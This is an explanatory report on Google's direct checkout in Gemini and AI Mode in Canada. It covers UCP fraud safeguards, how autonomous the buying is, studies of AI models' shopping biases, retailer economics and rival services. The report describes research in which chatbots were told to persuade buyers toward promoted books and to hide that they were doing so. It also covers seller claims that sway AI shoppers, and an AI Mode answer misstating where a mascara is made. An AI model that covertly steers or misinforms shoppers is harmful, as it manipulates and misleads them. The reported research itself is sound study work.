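If the jacket purchase does not use AP2, the shop and the buyer have no signed mandates to consult when they disagree about the price. They would have to use ordinary records, such as the confirmation email and the session stored by the shop. According to Google's help page for its older agentic checkout, an American shopper's purchase will fail if the price rises after they approve it. That is a different service, so the rule may not apply to direct checkout in Canada.

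### How the standard tries to prevent fraud

One risk identified in UCP's specification is that a criminal could pretend to be Google and send orders to the jacket shop. To prevent this, the shop can require Google to sign its requests, or give Google a secret password in advance. UCP recommends such a check but does not require it, although shops must sign the order updates they send to Google.

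When a shop checks a signature, the signature must cover the contents of the order and the web address Google sent it to. Otherwise, a criminal could copy a genuine signature from one request and attach it to another. UCP also recommends that shops recognise repeated payment requests, so that a lost reply or a second click does not charge the buyer twice.

Profiles create a different risk because the shop's computer has to open a web address that a stranger may have supplied. An attacker could use this to make it connect to a private part of the shop's own network. Shops must refuse addresses that lead to private networks and must not follow redirects to other pages. They should also limit how much data they download. A shop can avoid much of this work by keeping a list of approved services, which would be sensible for a small retailer that only wants orders from Google.

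The August release also tightened the rules for extensions. Each extension's name is based on its creator's internet domain, and Google must check that its technical description comes from that domain. In April, Google already had to make this check but was only advised to reject an extension that failed, whereas now it must do so. This stops a stranger from publishing a false loyalty extension under the jacket shop's name, but it does not show that the shop's real extension is safe. UCP's designers describe the check as proof of "provenance, not trust".

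These rules apply to the messages between computers. They don't protect a buyer if Gemini recommends the wrong jacket and the buyer approves it, because the order would be valid and the shop would have no reason to reject it.

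## How much does the AI decide?

In direct checkout, Google's AI selects the products a shopper sees, and the shopper decides which one to buy. The term "agentic commerce" suggests a larger role for the AI, as does Quintet's headline, "Google Gemini Can Now Buy Stuff for You in Canada". Google uses similar wording on its help page, where it writes that "Gemini makes the purchase for you" after the shopper presses "Pay with GPay".

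Jean-Philippe Gauthier of Google Canada gave a more modest account, closer to how the service works, in a French interview with the technology podcast Mon Carnet. Gauthier said that an agent completing the whole transaction is "not at all" what happens today (translated). Once the shopper has picked a product, filling in the card and address and working out the total don't require an AI's judgement. Online shops with saved customer accounts have done both for years.

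Google's use of the word "agentic" doesn't reliably indicate what a service does by itself. *Prepare your Merchant Center account*, a Google page for developers, uses the heading "Agentic checkout eligibility" for the setting that makes a product eligible for direct checkout, but Google also uses "agentic checkout" as the name of the older American feature.

### From suggesting to buying unattended

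*Preference Is Not Permission* (2026), a paper on when a shopping agent may buy without asking, ranks an agent's possible actions from least to most independent: recommend, shortlist, cart, checkout, purchase. A shorter scale is enough to compare Google's services.

| Level | What the software does | What the person does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggest | Finds and compares products | Orders from the shop | The Gemini app in Canada before November 2026 |
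| Prepare an order | Also fills in the payment and delivery details | Picks the product and approves the order | Direct checkout |
| Wait for a price | Watches the price, then goes through the shop's checkout | Sets the product and price in advance, then approves | Agentic checkout in the US |
| Buy unattended | Chooses a product and pays for it | Gives instructions in advance | The test agent in *Preference Is Not Permission* |

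Direct checkout belongs on the second level. Agentic checkout is more independent because Google keeps working after the shopper has left, but it still asks before paying. Digital Commerce 360's *Google debuts agentic checkout and AI Mode shopping features for the holidays* (2025) describes another feature from the same American launch that works without the shopper, in which Google phones local shops to ask whether they have a product in stock.

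At the top of the scale, someone has to decide when the agent should stop and ask. The test agent in *Preference Is Not Permission* has instructions to complete the purchase and not to bother the user unless truly necessary. A second, cheaper AI model checks whether the shopper's stated concern and the product information justify the purchase. If they don't, the agent may only ask the shopper for confirmation. Direct checkout doesn't need this safeguard because it always asks the shopper to confirm.

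### How products reach the shopper

The AI has more influence earlier, when it narrows billions of listings to a handful. The listings come from the Shopping Graph, and Google says it updates two billion of them every hour. Much of the detail comes from retailers. Google's *New tech and tools for retailers* announced dozens of new product attributes for Merchant Center, meant to help shoppers discover products in AI Mode and Gemini. One of Google's sample questions is which of several backpacks has room for a large water bottle. If a shop supplies that detail, the AI can match it to the question.

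Gauthier told Mon Carnet that Google uses the same algorithm here as in its other results, with signals that include the shopper's purchase history. The Gemini app can also personalise product recommendations for eligible users through its Personal Intelligence feature. Two people who ask for the same kind of jacket may therefore see different ones.

Google does not publish how much weight it gives each signal. A shopper who sees a Simons jacket first can't tell how much of that ranking is due to the request and how much to an earlier order from Simons.

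It is also unclear whether offering a product through direct checkout raises its ranking. Gauthier's answer suggests that such products have no separate ranking, but the option to buy could still be one of the signals in the shared algorithm. Google covers product ranking in its UCP questions and answers for retailers. An independent check would need an experiment, which is possible because checkout is off by default and retailers switch it on product by product. A retailer could switch it on for half of a set of similar products and compare how often Gemini shows each half.

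### How firmly Gemini recommends products

The best recent evidence on real answers comes from a study from the Netherlands, *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues, 2026). The researchers took 117 product questions that people had asked chatbots and, in September 2026, submitted each one three times to ChatGPT, Gemini and Google Search. For Google Search, they recorded AI Overviews, the summaries that Google shows above some search results.

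Gemini recommended products less forcefully than ChatGPT. Among answers that recommended a product, 7 per cent of Gemini's stated a preference in the first person ("my pick would be"), compared with 79 per cent of ChatGPT's. Gemini's answers called a product the "best" in 43 per cent of cases, compared with 73 per cent for ChatGPT. Of these Gemini answers, 94 per cent also included a question to narrow down the request.

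Gemini often recommended different products when asked the same question again. When Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues repeated a question, on average 29 per cent of all the different products named across the two answers appeared in both. Two answers of five products each would therefore share a little over two. The true overlap is probably higher, because the researchers counted "iPhone 14" and "Apple iPhone 14" as different products. Even so, a shopper who asks Gemini once sees only some of the products it might have suggested.

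Product reviews may matter in addition to retailers' data. Editorial and review sites made up 45 per cent of the websites Gemini displayed as sources, though the study could not establish how much they influenced the recommendations.

These results are only a rough guide to direct checkout. The researchers did not test AI Mode, and they used Gemini while signed out, but buyers in the Gemini app must sign in. A purchase history might make the answers more consistent for one person, or make them differ more from what a stranger would see.

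### What AI models choose when they shop alone

Researchers know more about what AI models do when they make the whole choice themselves. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) tested Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in a mock online store that showed eight products in two rows of four. The researchers asked each model to buy one product for a typical person. They ran about 500 rounds for each of eight kinds of product, from toothpaste to washing machines, shuffling the positions and randomly changing prices, ratings, review counts and tags.

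To separate these effects, they fitted a standard model of choice. Each product has a score, U, which adds up the effects of its position, price, tags and so on. The probability that the AI picks product j is:

```
P(j) = exp(U_j) / (exp(U_1) + exp(U_2) + ... + exp(U_8))
```

With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the tag "Overall Pick" added 1.897 to a product's score, which multiplied its odds of selection by exp(1.897), or about 6.7. A product with a 10 per cent chance of selection would rise to 0.67 / (0.67 + 0.90), or about 43 per cent. A "Sponsored" tag would instead lower that product's chance from 10 to 7.9 per cent.

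All three models were more likely to choose products in the top row, but by different amounts. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, moving a product up a row would raise its chance of being chosen from 10 per cent to about 13.5 per cent. A product that Claude Sonnet 4 chose 4.5 per cent of the time in the bottom right corner was chosen about five times as often in the middle of the top row. Telling the models to ignore position made little difference.

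Allouah and colleagues then replaced the page with a plain list of product data, which is probably closer to what Gemini receives from the Shopping Graph. Position still mattered. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 favoured the first product on the list, and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured the third.

The wording of a product's description also affected sales in some tests. A second AI rewrote one product's description, with instructions not to invent features. Sales did not change significantly in three quarters of the tests, but some of the gains in the rest were large. An iPhone cover, for example, gained 23.6 percentage points when Gemini 2.5 Flash was the buyer.

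*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft-led study, found much less sensitivity to list order. It simulated a market in which customers' AI agents searched for restaurants or building contractors, exchanged messages with the businesses' agents and paid. When three businesses differed only in their place on the list, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose each business about equally often. Gemini 2.5 Flash was in both experiments, so a better model does not explain the difference. The task may explain it, because agents in the simulated market could question the businesses before choosing, while those in the mock store had to decide from what was on the page.

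The agents did strongly prefer the first offer they received, accepting it in 60 to 100 per cent of cases. This has little bearing on direct checkout, where Google contacts one shop after the shopper has picked a product. The agents also made worse purchases when they saw more search results, which is more relevant to an AI that sifts through listings. Bansal and colleagues measured the value customers got minus what they paid. When the agents saw 100 results instead of three, this fell by 4 per cent with GPT-4o, 44 per cent with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting and 65 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4.

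### Do newer models have the same weaknesses?

Particular biases can disappear or reverse when a model is updated. In the mock store, the preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured the bottom row and the official release favoured the top. By September 2026, the Gemini website was giving signed-out visitors a newer model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite.

Later tests suggest that list order has become less important, but sellers' claims have not. *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (2026) scored models on how often they recommended the right option. Changing the position of options moved Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy by no more than about 2 points. In the shopping test, claims such as "Sold 50k+ units" lowered every model's accuracy, by 18.5 to 24.5 points.

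In the simulated market, the result had been more reassuring, as invented popularity claims and awards did little to sway GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Gemini 2.5 Flash. Customers in that market had specific requirements, such as a particular dish and outdoor seating, so an agent could check whether a business met them. Claims about high sales may have more influence when several products would meet the customer's needs.

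In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) worked out how much money such sentences are worth. They showed a model two products with the same price, rating and specifications, and added one sentence to one of them. They then raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. The table gives that price increase for headphones.

| Sentence added | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet | Llama 3.3 70B |
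|---|---|---|---|
| "Chosen by over 1,000 customers." | 1.3% | 0.4% | 0% |
| "Our best-selling model, chosen by over 10,000 customers." | 12.9% | 1.8% | 13.4% |
| "Recommended by audio experts." | 19.8% | 1.6% | 14.0% |
| "Only a few left in stock." | 1.6% | 0% or less | 0% |

The best-seller sentence was worth about $17 to GPT-4o on a $130 product. Paying more for something popular can be reasonable, since popularity can be a sign of quality. Another test worded the same fact in two ways. One product had the sentence "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" and the other "1 out of 10 buyers returns it". GPT-4o accepted a price 22.3 per cent higher for the first wording, while the wording made no difference to Llama's choices.

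These percentages should not be applied to Gemini, because Buecheler and colleagues tested no Google model and mainly studied GPT-4o, which is old. They also used only six pairs of headphones and six pairs of coffee machines across 113,472 trials. The large differences between models are the more useful finding, because they show that a retailer or regulator would have to test the model Google uses.

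### What changes when a person makes the final choice

In all of these experiments, the AI made the final choice. In direct checkout, a Canadian can reject a bad suggestion. Bansal and colleagues favour this kind of arrangement, in which agents assist but people keep control of important actions. But shoppers can only choose from the products they see. In the mock store, the models never picked some brands of stapler. An AI that chose in a similar way could leave those brands off a short list without the shopper noticing.

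The order of a list may also influence people more than AI models. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) reports that people showed a stronger position bias than AI agents when both chose from randomly ordered options.

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested human buyers advised by an AI. In the study, 2,012 people chose an e-book to keep, using either a search page or a chatbot that ran on one of five models, including Gemini 3 Pro. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books for promotion.

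| How the service promoted the books | People who chose a promoted book |
|---|---|
| Search page, promoted books near the top | 22.4% |
| Chatbot, promoted books first but described neutrally | 26.8% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% |

Random choice would have produced about 20 per cent. Putting the books first in the chat had a small effect, not significantly larger than that of the search page. Persuasion had a large effect, which the warning and labels did not significantly reduce. When the chatbot tried to persuade people and showed no warning, only 22 per cent of them reported noticing a bias. The five models did not differ significantly.

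Salvi and colleagues told the chatbots to push certain books, so their highest figures show what a company could do rather than what Google does. The neutral chatbot is probably a closer comparison for Gemini, because Gemini rarely stated a personal preference in the Dutch study. Choosing a free e-book is also a smaller decision than buying a C$128 jacket, and people might take more care when spending their own money.

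Shoppers can leave less to the AI by being specific. When Allouah and colleagues told the models to put price first, price affected the models' choices much more and the "Overall Pick" tag affected them less, though position still had some influence. In the Gemini app, a shopper can do something similar by naming what to compare, such as material and price.

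## What do Google and the retailers gain and give up?

A retailer that joins direct checkout hopes to sell to shoppers who would otherwise have given up before paying. In exchange, it can expect fewer visits to its own website, where it could have shown those shoppers other products, and it depends more on Google to show its products to shoppers. Google has published no commission for the service, so advertising is the most likely way for Google to make money from it.

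### Why the first retailers may have joined

When Loblaw, which owns Shoppers Drug Mart, announced its agreement with Google in February 2026, its chief digital officer, Lauren Steinberg, called agentic commerce "a natural evolution of how our customers want to shop", according to P2PI. Loblaw's customers could not yet buy from it through Google, so she was predicting how they would want to shop.

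Under the agreement, Loblaw is also expanding its use of Vertex AI, Google's platform for building and running AI software. It already used Google's cloud services in merchandising, its supply chain and its stores. Google therefore gains more cloud business as well as a well-known seller. The agreement also includes clothing, which most people don't buy at Shoppers Drug Mart, so Loblaw may want to add its Joe Fresh clothing brand later, though Google did not name the brand in November.

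lululemon changed its own checkout a week before Google's launch. It added Shopify's Shop Pay to its Canadian and American websites, as reported by Rivett (2026), in *lululemon Adds Shopify's Shop Pay to Canadian and U.S. Online Stores*. Nick Engel, a senior vice president at lululemon, said the company tries to "meet our guests where they are". Engel was talking about Shop Pay, so the remark doesn't explain why lululemon joined Google, but the same reasoning would fit.

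The Shop Pay agreement shows that lululemon will let another company handle part of a sale if it can keep its existing e-commerce system. The agreement also made lululemon's products available in Shopify's Shop app. Neither company disclosed how much traffic or revenue it expected from the app.

Simons probably wants to reach new customers. It has far fewer stores than Shoppers Drug Mart, so many Canadians have never visited one. Someone in a town without a Simons might discover the chain by asking Gemini for a winter coat. But a department store also makes money when people browse, and a shopper who buys one coat in Gemini doesn't browse the store's other products.

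Merchants on Shopify, which developed UCP with Google, have the easiest technical route. They manage their sales through AI services in one place, Agentic Storefronts. The Paypers' *Shopify launches Agentic Storefronts across major AI platforms* explains that this spares them from building a separate connection for each service. Brands whose main online store runs on other software can pay for a separate Agentic plan to list their products in Shopify's catalogue.

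A Shopify merchant that wants a "Buy" button in Gemini needs the approval of both Shopify and Google. Under Shopify's *Agentic Storefronts Supplemental Terms of Service*, Shopify alone decides which stores are eligible, and each AI service can add its own requirements.

### What happens to PC Optimum points

Members of PC Optimum, Loblaw's loyalty programme, earn points on purchases at Shoppers Drug Mart and Loblaw's supermarkets and spend them on later purchases. Direct checkout does not apply loyalty rewards yet, so a member who buys shampoo through Gemini may miss points they would have earned on the Shoppers Drug Mart website.

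Loblaw could in principle add the points afterwards by matching the buyer's name and email address, which it receives with the order, to a PC Optimum account. Neither Google nor Loblaw has announced that Loblaw does this.

The loyalty programme matters to Loblaw because points give people a reason to come back and membership connects what someone buys at the pharmacy with what they buy at the supermarket. Loblaw can use that record to choose offers for each member. If it can't connect a Gemini order to an account, that order is missing from the record.

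Adding loyalty rewards to direct checkout would fix that problem but could make shoppers less likely to buy from retailers directly. Search Engine Journal's *Google's UCP Checkout Brings New Tradeoffs For Retailers* says that if rewards and saved preferences work more smoothly on Google, some shoppers may prefer to buy there, where the retailer has less control. A PC Optimum member who could earn and spend points in Gemini would have less reason to open Loblaw's app.

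### Is an extra sale worth a lost visit?

Google's main argument to retailers is that people abandon purchases when they have to switch between tabs, apps and stores. Quintet reports Google's view that this switching sharply increases abandoned carts. On its help page for retailers, Google says only that direct checkout "may help boost confidence and reduce cart abandonment".

The argument is plausible, but a retailer can remove much of the same inconvenience on its own website. It can use the kind of link that replaced Buy on Google in 2023, which opens the retailer's checkout directly. Shop Pay lets returning users pay on lululemon's site with one tap. Because lululemon can link shoppers to a fast checkout of its own, it probably gains less from Google's direct checkout than it would if its website were slow and asked every visitor to create an account.

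Retailers give up some control over what customers see and do around the sale. Before the American launch, one retailer wrote to Search Engine Journal that it worried customers would never visit its store, would see accessories from other sellers, and would lose their connection with the brand. In Search Engine Journal's example, someone buying a camera on the retailer's own site might also see lenses, memory cards and cases that the retailer has chosen to go with it.

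Some retailers would also lose advertising income. Loblaw sells ads on its websites to the brands it stocks, and shoppers who pay inside Gemini see fewer of those ads.

Whether a retailer gains overall from direct checkout depends mostly on how many of those orders are sales it wouldn't otherwise have made. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a shop makes a profit of C$40 on the C$128 jacket from the earlier example. Suppose also that buyers on the shop's own website add enough hats and gloves to bring in another C$10 of profit on average, while buyers in Gemini add nothing.

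Out of every 100 jackets sold through direct checkout, let *n* be the number that the shop would have sold on its own website anyway. The shop gains C$40 on each extra sale and loses C$10 on each of the others:

```
change in profit = 40 × (100 − n) − 10 × n
```

The two effects cancel out when *n* is 80. The shop gains C$500 if it would have made 70 of the 100 sales anyway, and loses C$500 if it would have made 90. A retailer that counts only its Gemini orders could therefore think the service is a success while its total profit falls. To check whether the service raises total profit, it would have to compare similar products with and without the "Buy" button, counting sales on both Google and its own website.

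The trade-off also depends on what a retailer sells. Search Engine Journal suggests that shops competing on price, convenience and fast delivery lose less when a customer skips their website. Someone who has run out of a familiar moisturiser doesn't need to browse, so direct checkout suits Shoppers Drug Mart. Simons has more to lose because its selection is part of its appeal.

lululemon mainly sells its own brand, which gives it some protection. A person who asks for lululemon leggings will probably buy from lululemon wherever the checkout is. A person who asks for a well-known shampoo could buy the same bottle from Shoppers Drug Mart or from another pharmacy, so it matters more to Shoppers which seller Google shows.

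### What retailers still control

Gauthier responded to such worries in the Mon Carnet interview by saying that retailers keep full control of their prices and stock. This fits how UCP works, since the shop calculates the total and confirms the stock for every order. Google also says in its retailer Q&A that the shop's own terms apply to the sale and that the buyer must accept them during checkout.

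Retailers control their prices and stock, so Google can't sell a Simons coat at a price that Simons hasn't agreed to. But that control doesn't address the concerns of the retailer that wrote to Search Engine Journal, which was worried about visits, accessories and its brand.

Retailers can recover some control over how the checkout looks. Google offers a "native" connection, which uses Google's own checkout, and an "embedded" one, which Search Engine Journal describes as an option for a customised checkout. The embedded version might let Simons keep more of its own design, but it can't restore the browsing that shoppers do on a retailer's site before checkout.

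In January 2026, Search Engine Journal listed three practical matters that Google had not explained. Google's help pages now cover most of the first and parts of the other two.

| Retailers' question | Google's answer | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Can we limit checkout to certain products? | Yes, retailers mark each eligible listing | Whether Google will accept the retailer at all |
| Can we tell these orders from our own? | Yes, Google's requests carry identifying labels | How much retailers learn about people who looked but didn't buy |
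| Do we get the customer's data? | Yes, the same information as in a direct purchase | How much retailers learn about the conversation before the purchase |

The last row probably matters most in the long run. Google tells retailers that they "retain full ownership" of their customer relationships and data, but it also keeps the information shown under "My orders" until the user asks Google to delete it.

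Google also knows what happened before the order. Suppose a shopper asks Gemini to compare three rain jackets, rejects one for its colour and another for its price, then buys the third from Simons. Simons learns who bought the jacket and where to send it. If the shopper had used Simons' own website, the retailer could also have seen which other jackets they looked at. In Gemini, Google is better placed than Simons to learn why the shopper chose that jacket.

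Retailers will get some information about this earlier stage. In May, Google announced a Merchant Center tool that compares a brand's "share of voice" (how much of the attention it gets) in Google's AI services with that of similar brands. Canada was among the first five countries due to receive it. The tool could show lululemon that it appears less often than a competitor, but that is much less detailed than a record of visits to lululemon's own site.

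Direct checkout also makes it harder to turn a buyer into a regular customer. The retailer has the buyer's email address, but the usual consent rules still apply to sending advertising. Google plans to let shoppers opt in to marketing during checkout in a future update. Until then, a first-time customer who buys through Gemini may be worth less to a retailer than one who signs up for its newsletter at the retailer's own checkout.

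### How much retailers depend on Google's ranking

Google tells retailers that the native connection "does not influence how we rank your offers", though a retailer might join direct checkout hoping to appear higher in Gemini's answers. The experiment described earlier could test Google's claim.

Even if the statement is correct, the "Buy" button could give participants an advantage. Two jackets may rank equally, but one takes two taps to buy and the other requires visiting another website. If more people buy the first, it will appear in more purchase histories, which Gauthier said are among the signals Google uses. Over time, joining could therefore raise a shop in some people's results.

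An audit in late November found that a few words can change which brand comes first in AI Mode. *What Google AI Recommends When Shoppers Ask for Canadian-Made Beauty* (Patterson, 2026) describes the audit, which was run by Lara Tutton, founder of AIO Mapper, a company that specialises in how brands appear in AI answers. Tutton sent the same 100 prompts, half in English and half in French, to AI Mode twice, once with Toronto as the location and once with Montréal. Of the 200 requests, 198 returned usable answers.

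In a follow-up test, Tutton asked for ceramide moisturisers with and without a request for Canadian-made products. The request changed the first brand in all 20 comparisons. A shopper would want that change if the new brands made their products in Canada, but AIO Mapper found proof of Canadian manufacture for at least one of the top three products in only four of the 20 answers. The other products may also come from Canada, but AIO Mapper found nothing specific enough to confirm it.

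One answer was probably wrong. When asked in French for a Canadian-made mascara, AI Mode put TOK Beauty first and described its mascara as entirely made in Canada. It linked to a gift kit of three products, which TOK lists as made in Canada, but TOK's page for the mascara alone is labelled "Made in the USA". In the three other mascara comparisons, AI Mode answered the same request by putting Sans-Façon first, whose product page identifies its mascara as Canadian.

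This means a retailer's competitor can rank first because of a doubtful claim. Retailers can improve their chances by stating a product's origin clearly in their listings, but they can't control how AI Mode reads a competitor's page.

First place is not very stable either. Patterson reports that in a smaller pilot, changing the city or the language changed which brand came first about as often as repeating the prompt did. A shop that checks its position only once could easily mistake chance for success. Tutton ran the tests without a personal Google account, so the results don't include the effect of a shopper's purchase history. They also measure only which brands appear, not which ones people buy.

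### Does Google charge a commission?

Google has not published a commission for direct checkout in Canada, and none appears on its help page for retailers or in its questions and answers. Retailers could still have private agreements with Google, and a company as large as Loblaw might well negotiate its own terms.

The best information on fees concerns Shopify merchants and is almost a year old. In January 2026, PYMNTS's *Shopify Merchants to Pay 4% Fee on ChatGPT Checkout Sales* cited a report by the technology publication The Information that sales through AI Mode and Gemini would carry no additional fees "for now". Retail Brew's *Shopify merchants have to pay an additional 4% fee if customers buy* (2026) also described Google's service as free for the time being. Both articles appeared before direct checkout reached Canada, and the wording "for now" allows for a later fee.

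Google charged retailers a commission on Buy on Google until 2020, three years before it closed the programme. Dropping the commission did not attract enough merchants to save the programme, which suggests that free checkout alone won't persuade retailers to join this time.

Retailers still pay card processing fees. Forrester's *Manage The Emerging Costs Of Agentic Commerce* uses a common Shopify Payments rate of 2.9 per cent plus 30 cents. At that rate, which isn't Canadian but is close enough for an illustration, the fee on a C$100 order is C$3.20.

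The table adds two invented cases. In one, Google charges a 4 per cent commission, the rate reported for ChatGPT in January. In the other, the shop pays C$1 per ad click and one visitor in 25 buys something, so it spends C$25 for each order.

| How the C$100 order arrives | Card processing | Commission | Advertising | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopper goes to the retailer's own site | C$3.20 | None | None | C$3.20 |
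| Direct checkout, with no commission | C$3.20 | None | None | C$3.20 |
| Direct checkout, with a 4% commission | C$3.20 | C$4.00 | None | C$7.20 |
| Shopper clicks an advertisement and buys on the retailer's site | C$3.20 | None | C$25.00 | C$28.20 |

With these numbers, an unpaid Gemini listing that leads to a sale is therefore a bargain compared with an order won through advertising, and would be even with a 4 per cent commission. But if the shopper would have gone to the retailer's own website anyway, the retailer pays the commission and gets nothing for it. In the jacket example, the commission would cost about C$5 per order, and the shop would lose money if it would have made more than about 70 of the 100 sales without Google. With no commission, that threshold is 80.

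### How Google could earn money without a commission

Hospitality Today's *Placement, not commission* (2026), an opinion article about hotels, argues that Google would rather sell prominent placement in its results than take a share of each sale. A company that takes a commission gets drawn into payments, fraud, cancellations and customer complaints. By selling placement, Google can leave that work to the seller. The article predicts that Google will do the same in its AI services, because hotel search also started free and later gained paid listings. It presents this as an inference, since Google has announced no such plan for hotels in its cart.

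The prediction fits Google's history, but the argument against commissions is weaker than it seems. OpenAI's reported 4 per cent fee shows that an AI company can ask for a share of a sale while the merchant remains responsible for the order, and Google could do the same. Forrester leaves open whether AI companies will use fees to make money or keep them low to compete with each other.

A smoother checkout could also raise Google's advertising income indirectly. The advertising cost of an order is the price of a click divided by the share of visitors who buy. In the table, that was C$1 divided by 4 per cent, or C$25. If shoppers could buy straight from the advertisement and 5 per cent of them did, the cost would fall to C$20. A shop willing to pay C$25 could then offer C$1.25 per click. Because advertisers bid against each other for places, competition could push the price of a click towards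 that level, and much of the benefit would go to Google.

Google has begun to connect its advertising with UCP. Its Direct Offers, which began as a pilot in January 2026, show discounts in AI Mode to people who appear ready to buy. The Keyword's *Google rolls out UCP-powered checkout inside AI Mode and Gemini* reports that Google plans to add loyalty benefits and product bundles. If Loblaw took part, it might offer extra PC Optimum points to someone comparing sunscreens. Loblaw loses chances to promote products when shoppers skip its website, and these offers would restore some of them, but it would have to pay for the promotion.

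In May, Google said people would "soon" be able to buy on the spot from Direct Offers and from Shopping ads on YouTube, if the brand had connected to UCP. Someone watching a running video could then order advertised shoes without leaving YouTube. Google did not name a country for either feature.

| Google product | Use to a retailer | Position in Canada |
|---|---|---|
| Buying from Direct Offers | Sells at a discount inside AI Mode | Promised in May 2026, with no country named |
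| Buying from YouTube Shopping ads | Sells directly from an advertisement | Promised in May 2026, with no country named |
| AI performance insights | Compares a brand's visibility with similar brands | Canada included in the rollout announced in May |
| Conversational attributes | Adds product details that match the way people ask questions | Available to retailers worldwide |

Canadian retailers can already improve the information behind their unpaid listings. The November launch did not let shoppers buy directly from advertisements, and retailers planning their budgets cannot assume that this feature is available in Canada. When it arrives, they will have to watch whether paid offers draw attention away from the unpaid listings that make direct checkout cheap today.

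### Could Google become too powerful in online shopping?

The concern about competition is that Google would control both where people choose products and where they pay. Search Engine Journal compares this with Amazon, where independent sellers reach a huge number of customers but learn less about them and accept Amazon's rules. If enough Canadians started shopping in Gemini, retailers might feel they had to join on whatever terms Google set, including a commission introduced later.

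Google says that UCP is an open standard and that retailers remain the sellers. Both points are true, and they make the arrangement less restrictive than selling on Amazon. A retailer keeps its own stock system and website and can also use UCP to sell through other AI services, which should make it easier to leave Google for a competitor.

UCP is an open standard, so any company can read how it formats a price, but only Google knows how it chooses the products at the top of an answer. In practice, a retailer's freedom to leave depends on how many of its customers start their shopping on Google. Direct checkout is one month old and has few sellers, so it doesn't make Canadian retailers dependent on Google yet. Google's existing position in search is a better reason to worry about that dependence.

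Canada's Competition Bureau already has a case against Google, but it concerns advertising technology rather than checkout. The Bureau alleges that Google unlawfully tied together its tools for buying and selling advertising space on websites and used its position to shut out competitors. In November 2024, it asked the Competition Tribunal, which decides such cases, to order Google to sell two of the tools and pay a penalty. Google denies the allegations and says that buyers and sellers of advertising have plenty of choice. In 2025, it also challenged the penalty as unconstitutional.

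The Tribunal had not ruled by the end of 2025. The case concerns advertisements on other companies' websites, such as a banner on a news site. It does not concern direct checkout, Google Pay or the order in which Gemini shows products, so a victory for the Bureau would not by itself change how lululemon or Simons sells through Google.

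## How does it differ from other AI shopping services?

Google offers direct checkout only for shops that have agreed to it and built a connection. Amazon doesn't need such agreements for its assistant, which sells products on Amazon's site. Muse, an AI assistant from Meta, can order on a shop's website much as a person would, whether or not the shop has agreed. OpenAI tried an arrangement similar to Google's with ChatGPT's Instant Checkout feature, then cut it back.

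| | Alexa for Shopping (Amazon) | Direct checkout (Google) | Instant Checkout (OpenAI) | Muse (Meta) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who suggests products | Amazon's AI | Google's AI | ChatGPT | Muse |
| Who takes payment | Amazon | The retailer, through Google Pay | The retailer, through its payment processor | The shop, on its own website |
| Who is the seller | Amazon or an independent seller on its site | The retailer | The retailer | The shop |
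| What the retailer pays | Amazon's usual selling fees | No published commission | A reported 4% for Shopify merchants | No agreed fee |
| Can Canadians use it? | Yes | Yes, with a few retailers | No | Yes, but Amazon has blocked it |

The shopper normally approves the purchase in all four services. They differ more in which shops are available and how much say those shops have.

### Amazon's assistant

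Amazon announced Alexa for Shopping in Canada on 12 November 2026, eight days after Google's launch. *Amazon Launches Alexa for Shopping in Canada* (Blake, 2026) reported that the service would reach all Canadian customers within about a week, on Amazon.ca and in the Amazon Shopping app. The service is free and doesn't require a Prime membership or an Amazon Echo device.

Amazon's earlier AI shopping assistant, Rufus, arrived in Canada in October 2024, before AI Mode existed. Amazon's new service combines Rufus with Alexa+, the conversational version of its voice assistant.

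A customer can ask for a guide to televisions that compares features, prices and reviews from Amazon and the wider web. The assistant can also search past orders and fill a cart from a request such as "add my regular dog treats". Another tool shows how a product's price has changed over 30, 60 or 365 days. Blake thinks this may be the most useful feature, because it lets shoppers check whether a Black Friday discount is real.

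Amazon's shopping assistant draws on what people browse and buy on Amazon and what they tell Alexa at home, according to Toneguzzi (2026) in *Amazon launches AI shopping assistant in Canada*. Someone who asks an Echo to remember a birthday may later get suggestions for gifts that will arrive in time. Gemini is at a disadvantage for a repeat order of dog treats because the shopper first has to find a participating seller that stocks them.

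Amazon says more than 400 million customers worldwide used its AI shopping tools over 12 months. That figure includes people who asked one question and bought nothing.

The American version of Alexa for Shopping does more than the Canadian one. Digital Commerce 360's *Amazon launches AI agent Alexa for Shopping* (2026) includes Amazon's example of a customer who wants sunscreen added to the cart if the price falls to $10, but only if they haven't bought any in the last two months. The customer still reviews the cart and checks out. Canadians are due to get a simpler feature, Price Alerts, which notifies them when a product reaches their chosen price.

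Americans can also use the assistant to buy from some other retailers through a feature called Buy for Me, which places the order using the address and card saved with Amazon. Amazon says Buy for Me has grown from 65,000 products at launch to more than half a million. Amazon did not mention it among the Canadian features it described to Blake, so Canadians can probably buy only what is for sale on Amazon.

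Amazon charges independent sellers a percentage of each sale, which is 15 per cent for many kinds of product. On a C$100 order, that is C$15, compared with C$3.20 in card processing fees through Google's direct checkout. The two amounts aren't directly comparable, because Amazon's fee includes payment processing and gives the seller access to a very large number of customers. But the difference gives retailers a reason to try Google's service while it has no commission.

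Walmart also runs its own assistant. *Walmart Brings Sparky AI Shopping Assistant to Canada* (Rivett, 2026) reported on 2 November that Sparky had launched on Walmart.ca and in Walmart's app, where it helps people find products and make shopping lists. In the United States, Sparky's users place larger orders on average, but this may be because people planning a big shop are more likely to use it. A retailer with its own assistant keeps the website visits and advertising income that it might lose in Gemini, but only if shoppers come to its site.

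### What happened to checkout in ChatGPT

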